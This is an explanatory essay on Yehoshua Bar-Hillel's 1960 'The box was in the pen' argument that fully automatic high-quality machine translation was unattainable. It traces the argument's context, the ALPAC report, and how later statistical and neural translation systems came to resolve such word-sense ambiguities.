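# Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen" and claims that AI can never do something

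## The argument of 1960 and the research it was aimed at

In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue that computers could not translate as well as people do. Machine translation had then been a research field for about ten years, and Bar-Hillel was one of its first researchers. He argued that choosing between two meanings of "pen" requires knowing how big things are, that computers had no such knowledge, and that nobody could realistically supply it. Translation systems later handled sentences of this kind, so the case is useful for judging claims that AI can never do some particular thing.

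"The box was in the pen" comes from a four-sentence story in Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The box is in the pen, and John is very happy. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing utensil and an enclosure where small children can play. Anyone who knows English well immediately takes it to mean the playpen. A translator into French has to make the same choice, because "plume" can mean the writing utensil but not the enclosure.

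This is a case of word-sense ambiguity, in which one written word has several meanings and the reader must choose between them. Bar-Hillel noted that the machine has to work out what the English means before translating it. It would face this problem with almost any target language.

### Machine translation in the 1950s

Research on machine translation grew out of a memorandum that Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) suggested treating a foreign text as a message in code, so that a Russian article was "really written in English" and only needed decoding. He saw that words with several meanings would cause difficulty, and he proposed using the surrounding words to choose between them. Someone reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide can't tell whether "fast" means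 rapid or motionless. But if the hole also shows N words on either side, and N is large enough, Weaver wrote, "one can unambiguously decide the meaning of the central word."

The practical question was how small N could be. Weaver guessed that it might be zero in mathematics and very low in physics or chemistry. He thought perfect translation "almost surely unattainable", but that processes with a stated percentage of error were within reach. An early study encouraged this view. Bar-Hillel (1951) reported in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* that Abraham Kaplan, working for the RAND Corporation, had found that two words on each side reduced a word's ambiguity, on average, to near its minimum.

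Bar-Hillel wrote that early survey at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked on machine translation from May 1951 to July 1953. He held the first full-time post in the field, according to the historian Hutchins (1997), and organised its first conference there in June 1952. He already wrote in the survey that accurate translation without human help was "not achievable in the foreseeable future", because there was no feasible method for removing ambiguities of meaning. He reached this conclusion years before he made the argument about the pen.

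The public was more optimistic, especially after 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer, the IBM 701, translating Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules, which translated more than 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. *The New York Times* carried the story on its front page and told readers that the machine could pick the meaning "that best fits the context". *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the newspaper's report in full.

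The machine did something much narrower than that. The Russian stem "ugl-" could be translated as either "coal" or "angle". Each dictionary entry carried number codes, and under the rule for this stem, the program checked the code on the next item, the word's ending. The ending "-a" produced "angle" and "-ya" produced "coal". The program needed no facts about coal or angles. Hutchins adds that no entry had more than two English equivalents, that the rules searched only adjacent items, and that the team had written the codes for the non-chemistry sentences specially for the occasion.

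Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years" might be enough to make machine translation a fact in important fields. One newspaper went further, reporting that the machine would one day translate a Russian sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework, with the right sense of both "taxi" and "apron". It is unclear whether Dostert himself said this, but Bar-Hillel would later rule out just this kind of feat. Hutchins judged that the demonstration gave a false impression of how close good automatic translation was, and that sponsors then funded the field more freely than they should have.

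In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the whole field of machine translation amounted to about three full-time workers and ten thousand dollars a year in June 1952. For 1958 he put it at 200 to 250 full-time workers and three million dollars. In October and November 1958, by then a professor in Jerusalem, he visited almost all the major American research centres, and in February 1959 he reported on them to the US Office of Naval Research. The 1960 survey, published in the first volume of *Advances in Computers*, is a revision of that report. The argument about the pen appears in both, as Appendix IV in 1959 and Appendix III in 1960.

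Bar-Hillel was arguing against the pursuit of what he called fully automatic high quality translation (FAHQT), meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human correcting it. Some groups still pursued it. The MIT group, under his successor Victor Yngve, wanted to complete an analysis of the grammar and meaning of both languages first, and seemed unsure how long that would take. At Georgetown, a team under Ariadne Lukjanow claimed to have a method already for Russian chemistry texts. The team had sorted every Russian word in its material into some 300 classes of meaning. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, answered that no classification could eliminate ambiguity. He promised that, within a week of seeing the details, he would produce a Russian sentence from a chemical text that the procedure could not handle. Most other groups had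 already accepted, some very reluctantly, that FAHQT would not come soon, but he disagreed with them about whether it still made sense as a practical goal.

### The argument in five steps

Bar-Hillel did not number his steps, but the appendix divides fairly naturally into five.

1. A competent reader settles the meaning of "pen" at once by knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens. This is world knowledge: facts about things, as opposed to facts about words and grammar. The reader also assumes ordinary circumstances, since in a fairy tale or a dream a box could be inside a writing pen.

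2. More surrounding text does not give a machine that knowledge. Weaver's claim about N words on either side holds for intelligent readers, for whom people write books in the first place. Bar-Hillel called it a fallacy to carry the claim over to computers. Even a program that took in a whole book at a time, something nobody had more than vaguely outlined, would still lack the fact that decides the matter.

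3. Supplying the knowledge would take a "universal encyclopedia" in addition to a dictionary. Colleagues who heard the argument usually asked why one could not simply put the missing facts into the machine. Bar-Hillel found the question understandable and the idea "utterly chimerical".

4. The facts that people know are without limit, because people infer them. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for ever. Nobody keeps all these facts in memory. A machine might conceivably draw the same inferences, but there was as yet "no serious proposal" for making one do so as a person would in similar circumstances.

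5. Sentences like this one do occur sometimes, so a translation service that claims human quality must employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's translation before anyone uses it. The post-editor would have to correct meanings as well as polish the style.

The word "chimerical" does not fully answer the colleagues' question in step 3. A programmer in 1960 could have stored the usual sizes of boxes and pens and added a rule that large things do not fit inside small ones. Bar-Hillel anticipated this. He allowed that "a completely arbitrary and ad hoc procedure" might translate his sentence correctly, but said that its futility would show in the next example. The machine would need an encyclopedia because there is always another example that depends on a different fact. Step 4 makes the task harder, because even a very long list of facts would not be enough without some way of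 reasoning from them.

Step 5 depends on what counts as human quality. In the main survey, Bar-Hillel's standard was "the product of an average qualified translator". He granted that such translators make mistakes, some of which even a poor machine would avoid, and said that he was comparing only averages. He also admitted that he had no idea how often sentences of this kind turn up. He was ready to assume that they were rare in certain scientific texts, and that a whole page or even a whole article might contain none.

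These admissions fit badly with the step they are meant to support. If the comparison is between averages, a machine that misread one word in several articles could still do better than a translator who made other mistakes more often. Bar-Hillel could reply that no qualified translator would make this mistake. That is plausible, but it replaces the average with a stricter test, in which the machine must also avoid every error a person would find absurd.

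### Why partial success did not impress him

Researchers in the 1950s had two main ways of reducing ambiguity, and both worked well much of the time. One was to use a glossary for a single field, which Bar-Hillel (1954) explained with approval in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*. The German word "Rinde" means "cortex" in a text on brain surgery, so a glossary for that field can leave out "bark", "rind" and "crust". By 1960 Bar-Hillel was more worried about the rare exception, which a program using such a glossary would mistranslate without any sign of an error.

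The other way was to look at the neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel countered this with two sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." A program that translates "pen" as "plume" because "inkstand" is associated with writing gets the first sentence right and the second wrong, though both contain the same words. Two sentences that differ in one small respect that changes the right translation are now called a minimal pair, and they are a good test of whether a system has resolved an ambiguity or only followed an association between words.

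He also thought that his colleagues misjudged how much work was left. He called this the "80% fallacy", a name earlier writers had used for a similar mistake. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the earlier version of the appendix, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, which Bar-Hillel prepared for a conference in Paris in June 1959. A Russian sentence of twenty words, each with two possible English renderings, has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3⁴, or 81, combinations remain, and the job looks almost finished.

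Yet the program has dealt with sixteen of the twenty words, or 80 per cent, and those were the easy ones. The fallacy is to expect the last 20 per cent to take a quarter of the effort that the first 80 per cent did. Bar-Hillel expected it to take "many, many times" as much, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". In 1960 he lowered the starting figure to a few tens of thousands, assuming that seven or eight of the words have only one rendering, but kept the same argument. He estimated that the methods then available left at least five or six words unresolved in an average sentence of this length. He said he offered that figure "rather dogmatically", and he gave no measurements for it.

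### How much he claimed

Bar-Hillel stated his conclusion at three different strengths in 1960, and the differences matter when judging whether he was wrong. In an appendix to his survey, he wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to find the right sense of the word "pen". Later in the appendix, he wrote that FAHQT was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". In the body of the survey, he described the appendix as an almost complete demonstration that FAHQT was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

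An impossibility claim is a claim that no machine will ever do something, rather than that none does it now or will soon. The words "imaginable" and "altogether" express impossibility claims, while "foreseeable" does not. The survey's closing section is milder still. It calls FAHQT "not a reasonable goal" on the grounds that "at present" nobody knows how to build machines with the necessary knowledge or write programs that would use it intelligently.

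The five steps support the milder wording much better. Step 4 shows this most clearly, because Bar-Hillel concedes there that one could envisage a machine drawing the inferences that people draw, which makes such a program imaginable. His objection was that nobody had yet proposed a serious way of building one, which is a fact about the state of research around 1960.

Between 1959 and 1960, Bar-Hillel weakened his claim in one way and strengthened it in another. In the Naval Research report of 1959 he called the appendix "a proof", but a year later he called it "an almost full-fledged demonstration". The report also included a condition that is missing from the 1960 conclusion. He wrote that high-quality translation without human help was altogether unattainable "unless" people could build and program machines with "quasi-human intelligence, knowledge and knowledgeability". The claim is far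 easier to defend with that condition, because the condition specifies what would have to change.

Bar-Hillel softened his tone more consistently. In the Paris text he called full automation the researchers' "pet idea", said that they had "fool[ed] themselves" and their sponsors, and wrote of the "utter futility" of the encyclopedia proposal. He also defied "any of the MT experts gathered here" to show where he was wrong. For publication in 1960 he cut the words "pet" and "utter", wrote that the researchers had "misled themselves", and removed the challenge. He kept the claim about every imaginable program word for word.

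Bar-Hillel also qualified his argument when he discussed the MIT group. He wrote that machines that could not learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations, and he expected that the group would have to turn to learning machines if it kept to its aim. His strongest claim in that passage therefore does not cover learning machines, though he did not say that they would succeed. In the conclusion he mentioned speculation about a breakthrough from such machines, called it exciting, and said that he had left it aside.

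### The partnership he recommended

Bar-Hillel had a practical reason for wanting his colleagues to give up on full automation. He opened the appendix by complaining that no translation centre using computers existed, even as a plan, although such centres would save skilled translators a great deal of time. He blamed researchers who had persuaded themselves and their sponsors to wait for full automation. He thought that once they accepted that a human had to take part, the greatest obstacle to practical machine translation would be gone.

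Bar-Hillel argued that buyers of translation had to give up either quality or full automation. A machine could work alone if rough output was good enough, but where quality mattered, as he thought it did for scientists, he wanted the machine to work with a post-editor. It should offer several translations wherever it could not resolve an ambiguity, and should never choose a meaning merely because it was the most frequent.

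Bar-Hillel had illustrated this years earlier with the German sentence "Paul gibt seiner Schwester einen Apfel". He printed a column of English candidates under each word, such as "gives", "yields" and "renders" under "gibt", and "sister" and "nurse" under "Schwester". The post-editor, who need not know German, picks one from each column and smooths the result into "Paul gives an apple to his sister". Bar-Hillel had tried the task in 1951 and found it rather easy for a person, provided that the machine had first sorted out the grammar and word order, even though a 25-word sentence with two candidates for each word has tens of millions of possible combinations.

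By 1960 Bar-Hillel was discussing costs. Human translation from Russian into English cost between one and three cents a word in the United States. Typing the Russian text onto punched cards might cost half a cent a word, which would cancel much of the saving, so the scheme needed a machine that could read print. It also needed better dictionaries and experiments on how to divide the work. Given these, and some cooperation between groups that often repeated each other's work, he thought that subsidised centres could open within three to five years and soon compete on price. He doubted that editing would cost less than half as much as human translation of the same quality in the near future. He expected a steady effort to give machines more of the work as computers became cheaper and human labour more expensive, but saw "no good reason" to assume that machines could eventually do all of it,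 "certainly not in the near future".

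## From 1960 to 1975: stronger claims, the ALPAC report and a partial retreat

The usual reply to the argument about the pen was that someone should give the machine the facts it lacked. John McCarthy, an American mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made a detailed proposal of this kind in November 1958, a few months before the argument appeared. Bar-Hillel heard it at a conference on the mechanisation of thought in Teddington, near London.

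### McCarthy's proposal and the problem of relevance

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy noted that programmers were making progress on problems that people find hard, but not on simple verbal reasoning that nearly everyone can do. He proposed a program called the advice taker. People would give it facts as sentences in formal logic, and it would deduce from them what to do. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program's memory contains the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. From these it deduces that the person should walk to the car and then drive to the airport. To improve the program, a user would add another sentence instead of rewriting the code.

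In the *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. McCarthy had assumed that the right premises were at hand, but Bar-Hillel thought the decisive question was how a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few it needed. He also doubted that the conclusion followed, since a person in this situation might call a taxi or cancel the flight.

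McCarthy replied that he had meant the example to show what kinds of reasoning were involved, not to be a practical travel problem. He had put general facts into the memory because storing a ready-made sentence for every pair of places one could drive between would have been cheating. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once somebody had solved them there. Bar-Hillel did not believe this. McCarthy did not fully explain, in either his paper or his reply, how the program would collect its premises.

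The objection extends the argument about the pen. Even if a machine stored the usual size of every common object, it would still need a way to work out that size is the fact that matters in "The box was in the pen", rather than the colour of the box or the price of a pen. A complete encyclopedia would not solve this problem, and adding more facts would make it harder to pick out the relevant one.

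Margaret Masterman, who led a machine translation group in Cambridge, attacked the argument on different grounds. In a paper of May 1959, she called the supposed demonstration "all but self-refuting" because, in her experience, English speakers did not understand the test sentence anyway (Masterman, 1959). This is a fair complaint about the sentence on its own, but it is weaker against the full story about Little John and does not address other examples.

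### Learning machines, from "premature" to "still-born"

If a machine could learn, nobody would have to write the encyclopedia for it. Bar-Hillel kept this possibility open for most of a decade, including in his 1960 survey. In an early paper that Nirenburg (1995) quotes, he wrote that machines of the time had no "semantic organ", but that this might change "in the not too distant future". In the text he prepared for Paris, Bar-Hillel (1959) listed machines that learn to translate among the basic problems that he and his colleagues should by all means investigate.

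Bar-Hillel was more pessimistic by the spring of 1962. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, written for the general readers of *The Times Literary Supplement*, he reported that a small but apparently growing minority, himself included, now felt quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). He called complete automation "wholly utopian", because authors write for readers who have background knowledge and can reason from it.

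His example this time was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A machine cannot tell from the grammar whether the protons are slow too, though a physicist can usually tell from knowledge of the subject. This extends the argument about the pen from the meanings of words to the structure of phrases, and shows that the problem also arises in scientific writing. He added that computers could not "conceivably" have any counterpart of the physicist's knowledge, a claim of impossibility as strong as any he made in 1960.

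However, the article was still fairly cautious about machines that learn. Bar-Hillel called speculation about using them for translation "premature" at best. Three months later, he gave a lecture entitled "Why machines won't learn to translate well" at a NATO summer school in Venice. He said in it that two years of reading about artificial intelligence had brought him to "more radical conclusions" (Bar-Hillel, 1962, *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*).

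He began with five things a good human translator needs: mastery of the source language, mastery of the target language, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence. He had known since the early 1950s that computers would lack the background knowledge and the expertise. But he had hoped authors might unintentionally leave enough formal clues in their texts for a clever program to translate them without understanding them. "Well, it could have been so," he said, "but it just didn't turn out this way."

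Bar-Hillel had become less hopeful even about grammar. One of the best existing programs, from Anthony Oettinger's group at Harvard, had recently needed twelve minutes and about $100 of computer time to analyse a 35-word sentence. An improved version took about a minute, but both versions produced several analyses, and another program or a person had to choose among them. Bar-Hillel thought the kind of grammar most groups used needed an enormous number of rules to be even roughly adequate, and he urged them to switch to a more powerful kind.

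Enthusiasts suggested that a machine might learn what nobody could program. They pointed to the perceptron, a device that people could train to recognise patterns, and to the program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel's program did play better with practice. But Bar-Hillel pointed out that Samuel had given it the complete rules of the game, which are very simple, and had then spent several years working out a good set of strategies for it. Training only changed how the program ranked those strategies. It never had to discover a rule, complete a partial set of rules or add a strategy of its own. A machine learning to translate would have to do all of these things, so Bar-Hillel saw no serious basis for extrapolating from checkers to language.

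Some researchers proposed that computers could discover the rules of grammar by "induction" from large amounts of text. Bar-Hillel called induction "nothing but a magic word" in this context. He said that every attempt to turn inductive inference into a formal procedure had failed, and that machines that performed it were even more of a pipe dream than machines that translated.

The obvious counterexample is a child. By the age of four or five, children have nearly mastered the grammar of their language after hearing and speaking, by Bar-Hillel's estimate, no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. He flatly denied that a computer could do the same. He argued that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have given a child's brain a special structure for language, so it is not a blank general-purpose computer. He called this structure the *faculté de langage*, a term from the linguist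 Ferdinand de Saussure, and admitted that people knew "close to nothing" about it. As further support, he noted that monkeys, whose brains he considered vastly superior to computers in many respects, had learned to use only four words with understanding after years of patient teaching.

He concluded that high-quality translation by fixed rules was dead, and that high-quality translation by learning was "still-born". As in 1960, the reasons he gave support a milder conclusion. The word "still-born" leaves no room for new principles, but he spoke of learning machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles", and he told his audience to forget about teaching grammar to computers "so long as" nobody could give one a starting state like a newborn infant's.

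He had also lost confidence in the partnership between machine and post-editor that he had recommended in 1960. In Venice he said that nobody had shown that any machine aid to translation was economically feasible, though he did not think the outlook was entirely bleak. He called most current work on machine translation a "wanton expenditure of research money".

### The ALPAC report

In a common version of the history, Bar-Hillel's argument led to *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), after which American government funding for machine translation largely ended. The National Academy of Sciences set up ALPAC in April 1964 to advise the three main sponsors of the research: the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it.

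The committee decided that the sponsors could justify spending on such research either as science relevant to their missions or as development that would soon save money, improve performance or meet an operational need. It judged that most of the work was development, so it first examined the market for translation and concluded that there was no shortage of translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. More than 500 translators had registered for work with the employment service in Washington.

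The Air Force was already running a machine translation service for Russian, with post-editors correcting the output. The service took 109 days on average to process a document, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force service cost about $36 per thousand Russian words, and the Joint Publications Research Service cost the equivalent of $21.60. The committee estimated what various methods would cost an imaginary agency that needed 11 million Russian words translated a year, and offered the figures "with diffidence".

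| Method | Estimated yearly cost | Committee's view of the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the agency's staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine translation with post-editing | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine translation without editing | Over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

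The committee compared the saving from using unedited machine output, about $14 per thousand words, with the cost of slower reading. It assumed that a reader's time cost $10 an hour, including overheads, and that a thousand words took 0.08 hours to read in human translation and 0.16 hours in machine output. The slower reading therefore cost 80 cents per reader for every thousand words. At that rate, machine output cost more overall once 18 people read the document, and one agency routinely distributed 175 copies.

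Bar-Hillel had made nearly the same calculation in *The Times Literary Supplement*. He imagined a hundred scientists each reading the same page, which would take them six minutes if a person had translated it and twelve if a machine had. Using the machine would save a translator two hours but waste ten hours of the scientists' time in total.

Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that machine output takes twice as long to read. ALPAC took this figure from its own experiment, but it also described another study in which readers of raw machine output were only 21 per cent slower. With that figure, the break-even point rises from 18 readers to more than 80. That is still well below 175, and the readers in the other study understood less of what they read, so the committee's conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin.

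John B. Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, ran the experiment. He took six English versions of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated each sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, and no student saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only "after considerable study". To measure what each version had lost, Carroll also had the students read a careful translation afterward and judge how much they learned from it. These ratings put the versions in almost the same order. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every human translation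 was clearly better on average than every machine translation.

The committee defined machine translation as producing useful output without human editing, and concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. It did not rule out that machine translation might arrive suddenly, but thought this very unlikely. It recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, along with practical ways of making human translation faster and cheaper.

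The report is also the source of the often-repeated figure that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) estimates that machine translation research in the United States received closer to $12 or 13 million. The total of $19.8 million included nearly $1.4 million for linguistic work in Pennsylvania that people at the time did not consider directly related to machine translation, about $100,000 for Masterman's group in England, and ALPAC's own budget. Hutchins suggests that up to two thirds of the Air Force's share, the largest item, may have gone to computer equipment. ALPAC acknowledged that other ways of counting would give other totals.

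### Whether Bar-Hillel brought it about

Bar-Hillel's name does not appear in the text of the ALPAC report or in its list of witnesses. The report uses the phrase "fully automatic high-quality machine translation", which is nearly his, without attribution. On the difficulty of meaning, the committee quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who had written in 1964 that the field had run into a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. Yngve nevertheless told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

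The one clear personal link between Bar-Hillel and the committee is Oettinger, a member who had endorsed Bar-Hillel's critique in print in 1963. Bar-Hillel had used Oettinger's program as an example in Venice. According to Hutchins, Oettinger and another member, David Hays, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. Bar-Hillel's argument may well have contributed to their disillusionment, but so may years of poor results from their own programs and other people's.

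ALPAC's evidence does include mistakes of the kind he described. In one sample, the Air Force system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another system printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants, between peas and a pine tree. An IBM study of four machine-translated articles found that post-editors had to correct multiple meanings and ambiguities in roughly 6 to 11 per cent of the words. But the study did not separate cases that need world knowledge from cases that a better glossary would settle. Ruling out "bow" in a list of plants takes little world knowledge, and Weaver's method of looking at the neighbouring words might have been enough.

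The report's findings on post-editing went against what Bar-Hillel had recommended in 1960. ALPAC asked 23 translators to translate one passage and to correct a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four fastest translators lost about a third of their output when post-editing, while the four slowest gained about as much. Only one of the 23 rarely had to consult the Russian. This counted against Bar-Hillel's early scheme, in which the post-editor did not need to know the source language.

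The committee could have reached its conclusion without the argument about the pen. It relied on prices, delays, readers' ratings and the supply of translators, and it wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been "some pressing need" for machine translation. The figures for 1965 would have been the same even if someone had proved that machines would one day resolve every ambiguity. The record supports the claim that Bar-Hillel helped to make pessimism respectable among specialists, at least one of whom then served on the committee, but it does not show that he caused the report.

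The report's effects are also easy to overstate. Hutchins says that it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and persuaded other scientists that the field was hopeless. But he also lists projects that had ended before it came out, at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and that only a few American institutions still had projects.

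### The standard of quality in 1971

Five years after ALPAC, the *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1971) adopted Bar-Hillel's definition of FAHQT and examined whether past and expected advances in linguistics and computing had made it a justifiable research aim. Twenty expert consultants from the United States and abroad took part.

Bar-Hillel contributed a paper in which he still saw a "dead end" for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, likewise held that computers "cannot predict meaning", and contrasted them with infants, who work out what a speaker intends and use that as a clue to the language.

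But Bar-Hillel withdrew his absolute use of "high quality", which had held every translation to the standard of a qualified translator. He now held that quality depends on the user and the situation, so the same translation can be good for one reader and inadequate for another. ALPAC had similarly written that a translation's quality must be adequate to the needs of the person who requests it.

This concession limits his old conclusion to readers who need what a qualified translator would give them. By the standard of 1971, a machine that misreads a word like "pen" could still produce a good translation for a chemist who only wants to know whether a Russian article is worth translating properly, provided the mistake does not affect the chemist's decision.

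## From the 1970s to 2026: how translation systems came to choose the right meaning

After 1970 some researchers wrote knowledge of the world into their programs by hand, as Bar-Hillel's colleagues had suggested. Later systems learned from text instead, at first using word counts and then neural networks.

### Knowledge entered by hand

In the early 1970s Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist then at Stanford University, wrote an English-to-French program that described each meaning of a word with a formula. Some formulas included preferences, such as a human object for "interrogate". In "The policeman interrogated the crook", the program therefore took "crook" to mean a criminal rather than a shepherd's staff. If the formula for "in" included a similar preference for things that hold other things, the program would choose the playpen in "The box was in the pen". But it would also wrongly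 choose the playpen in "The ink was in the pen", unless someone had added the fact that writing pens contain ink.

Sergei Nirenburg and others went further in the 1980s with knowledge-based machine translation, which relied on an ontology, a structured catalogue of the kinds of things in the world and their properties. An entry for playpens could include their usual size, and a rule could choose the right meaning of "pen" by comparing that size with the size of a toy box. But somebody had to supply every object, property and rule that might be needed to translate a text, which was manageable for one kind of technical manual but hopeless for newspapers or stories. Researchers later connected large databases of facts to other types of systems. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting improvements as modest.

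### Choosing by counts

Around 1990, researchers at IBM replaced hand-written knowledge with counts from large collections of translated text, above all the English and French proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. Bar-Hillel had rejected the principle of choosing translations by frequency thirty years earlier. Some groups in the 1950s wanted their programs to print the most frequent translation of any word whose meaning the programs could not resolve, which would give smooth output that was right about "95%" of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this was dangerous because a smooth translation gives readers few clues that something is wrong. He considered it poor work "in a misleading and soothing disguise" and argued that a machine should never decide on "purely frequential reasons", even if the counts were reliable.

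Bar-Hillel also doubted that collecting statistics was worth the effort, because existing grammars and dictionaries already drew on far more text than any research group could gather. That was true in 1960, but it stopped being true once computers could process millions of sentences.

Statistical machine translation translates an English sentence e by choosing the French sentence f that maximises P(f) × P(e|f). P(f) is the probability of f in French, estimated from French text. P(e|f) is the probability of e as a translation of f, estimated from translated text. By Bayes' theorem, the product is proportional to P(f|e), the probability of the French given the English, because P(e) is the same for every candidate f.

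"The box was in the pen" could be translated as "La boîte était dans le parc", where the pen is a playpen, or "La boîte était dans le stylo", where it is a writing pen. Suppose a simple system estimates the probability of each French word from the two words before it. The two translations differ only in the last word, so the probabilities of the other words cancel out in the comparison. The numbers below are invented.

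| Last word | Probability after "dans le" | Probability that its English counterpart is "pen" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| parc | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.00012 |
| stylo | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

"Parc" scores higher, by four to three. The figure of 0.02 is low because English speakers usually call a "parc" a park, but "dans le parc" is common enough in French to make up for this, mainly because people write about public parks. The system chooses the right word without using the sizes of boxes and pens. None of the numbers depends on the box either, so the system would also translate "pen" as "parc" in "The ink was in the pen".

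An obvious fix is to count which words occur together, so that "ink" raises the probability of "stylo", but such a count cannot separate the two sentences in Bar-Hillel's inkstand pair. Suppose that translators used "stylo" for "pen" in 95 of every 100 sentences that also contained "inkstand" (again an invented figure). The program will choose "stylo" even in "The inkstand was in the pen", and more text would only make the 95 per cent estimate more exact. The program needs to represent which thing is inside the other. Later statistical systems translated whole phrases, which captured some word order, but most long phrases never occurred in the training text, so the systems had no counts for them.

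In July 2016, shortly before Google Translate began to switch to neural networks, commercial systems still had trouble with much easier choices. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) proposed testing them with Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. Readers can tell what "it" refers to because they know that large things don't fit into small ones, the same kind of knowledge they need to understand Bar-Hillel's sentence. A translator into French has to make this choice because the word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine.

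Davis worked mostly with "they", which is "ils" in French for men or mixed groups and "elles" for women. In one example, Fred and George knocked on Jane and Susan's door, but "they" did not answer ("elles") or did not get an answer ("ils"). Terry Winograd's original example, in his 1970 thesis, was also about choosing between "ils" and "elles".

The systems failed even on easier sentences. Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "they" in "The girls sang a song and they danced" as the French masculine "ils", although the girls are the only people in the sentence. Davis could not construct any English sentence that any of the systems translated with the feminine plural pronoun, "elles". Because the masculine is almost certainly more common in text, he considered always choosing it a reasonable strategy for want of a better one. That strategy chooses the pronoun by frequency alone.

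### How a neural network represents "pen"

Most current systems use the Transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, called attention, lets the numbers that represent a word depend on the other words in the text. With "The box was in the pen" it works roughly like this:

1. The network replaces each word with a long list of numbers. At this point "pen" has the same list in every sentence. The network also encodes the position of each word, so that word order can affect the result.

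2. From the list for "pen" the network calculates a second list, called a query, and from the list for every word it calculates one called a key. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means that the other word is relevant to "pen". The network converts the totals into weights that add up to 1, which might be 0.4 for "in", 0.3 for "box" and 0.3 for everything else.

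3. The network calculates a third list for each word, called a value, and averages the values using these weights. It adds the average to the list for "pen", which now includes information from "in" and "box".

4. The network repeats this through many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in each. One layer might register that "in" stands before "pen", which makes the pen the container. A later layer might combine "container" with "box". In "The pen was in the inkstand", "in" comes after "pen", so the same calculation gives a different result.

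5. When the network writes the French sentence, it uses these lists to calculate a probability for every possible next word. If the list for "pen" has moved towards the enclosure, "parc" gets a higher probability than "stylo".

Real networks rarely divide the work so neatly. Many language models process text only from left to right, so if "pen" comes before "inkstand", they cannot add "inkstand" to the list for "pen". They can still combine information from both words when they generate the translation.

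Attention lets "box" affect "pen", but the model has to learn from training that boxes are larger than writing pens. A large language model starts with random settings and predicts the next word in a text. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts billions of settings to make the actual next word more probable. The training text mentions pens in pockets, toddlers in playpens and toys in boxes, and settings that reflect the sizes of these things improve many predictions. Nobody enters the sizes, and the finished model has no list of them. The model learns from text by induction, which Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1962 as a magic word.

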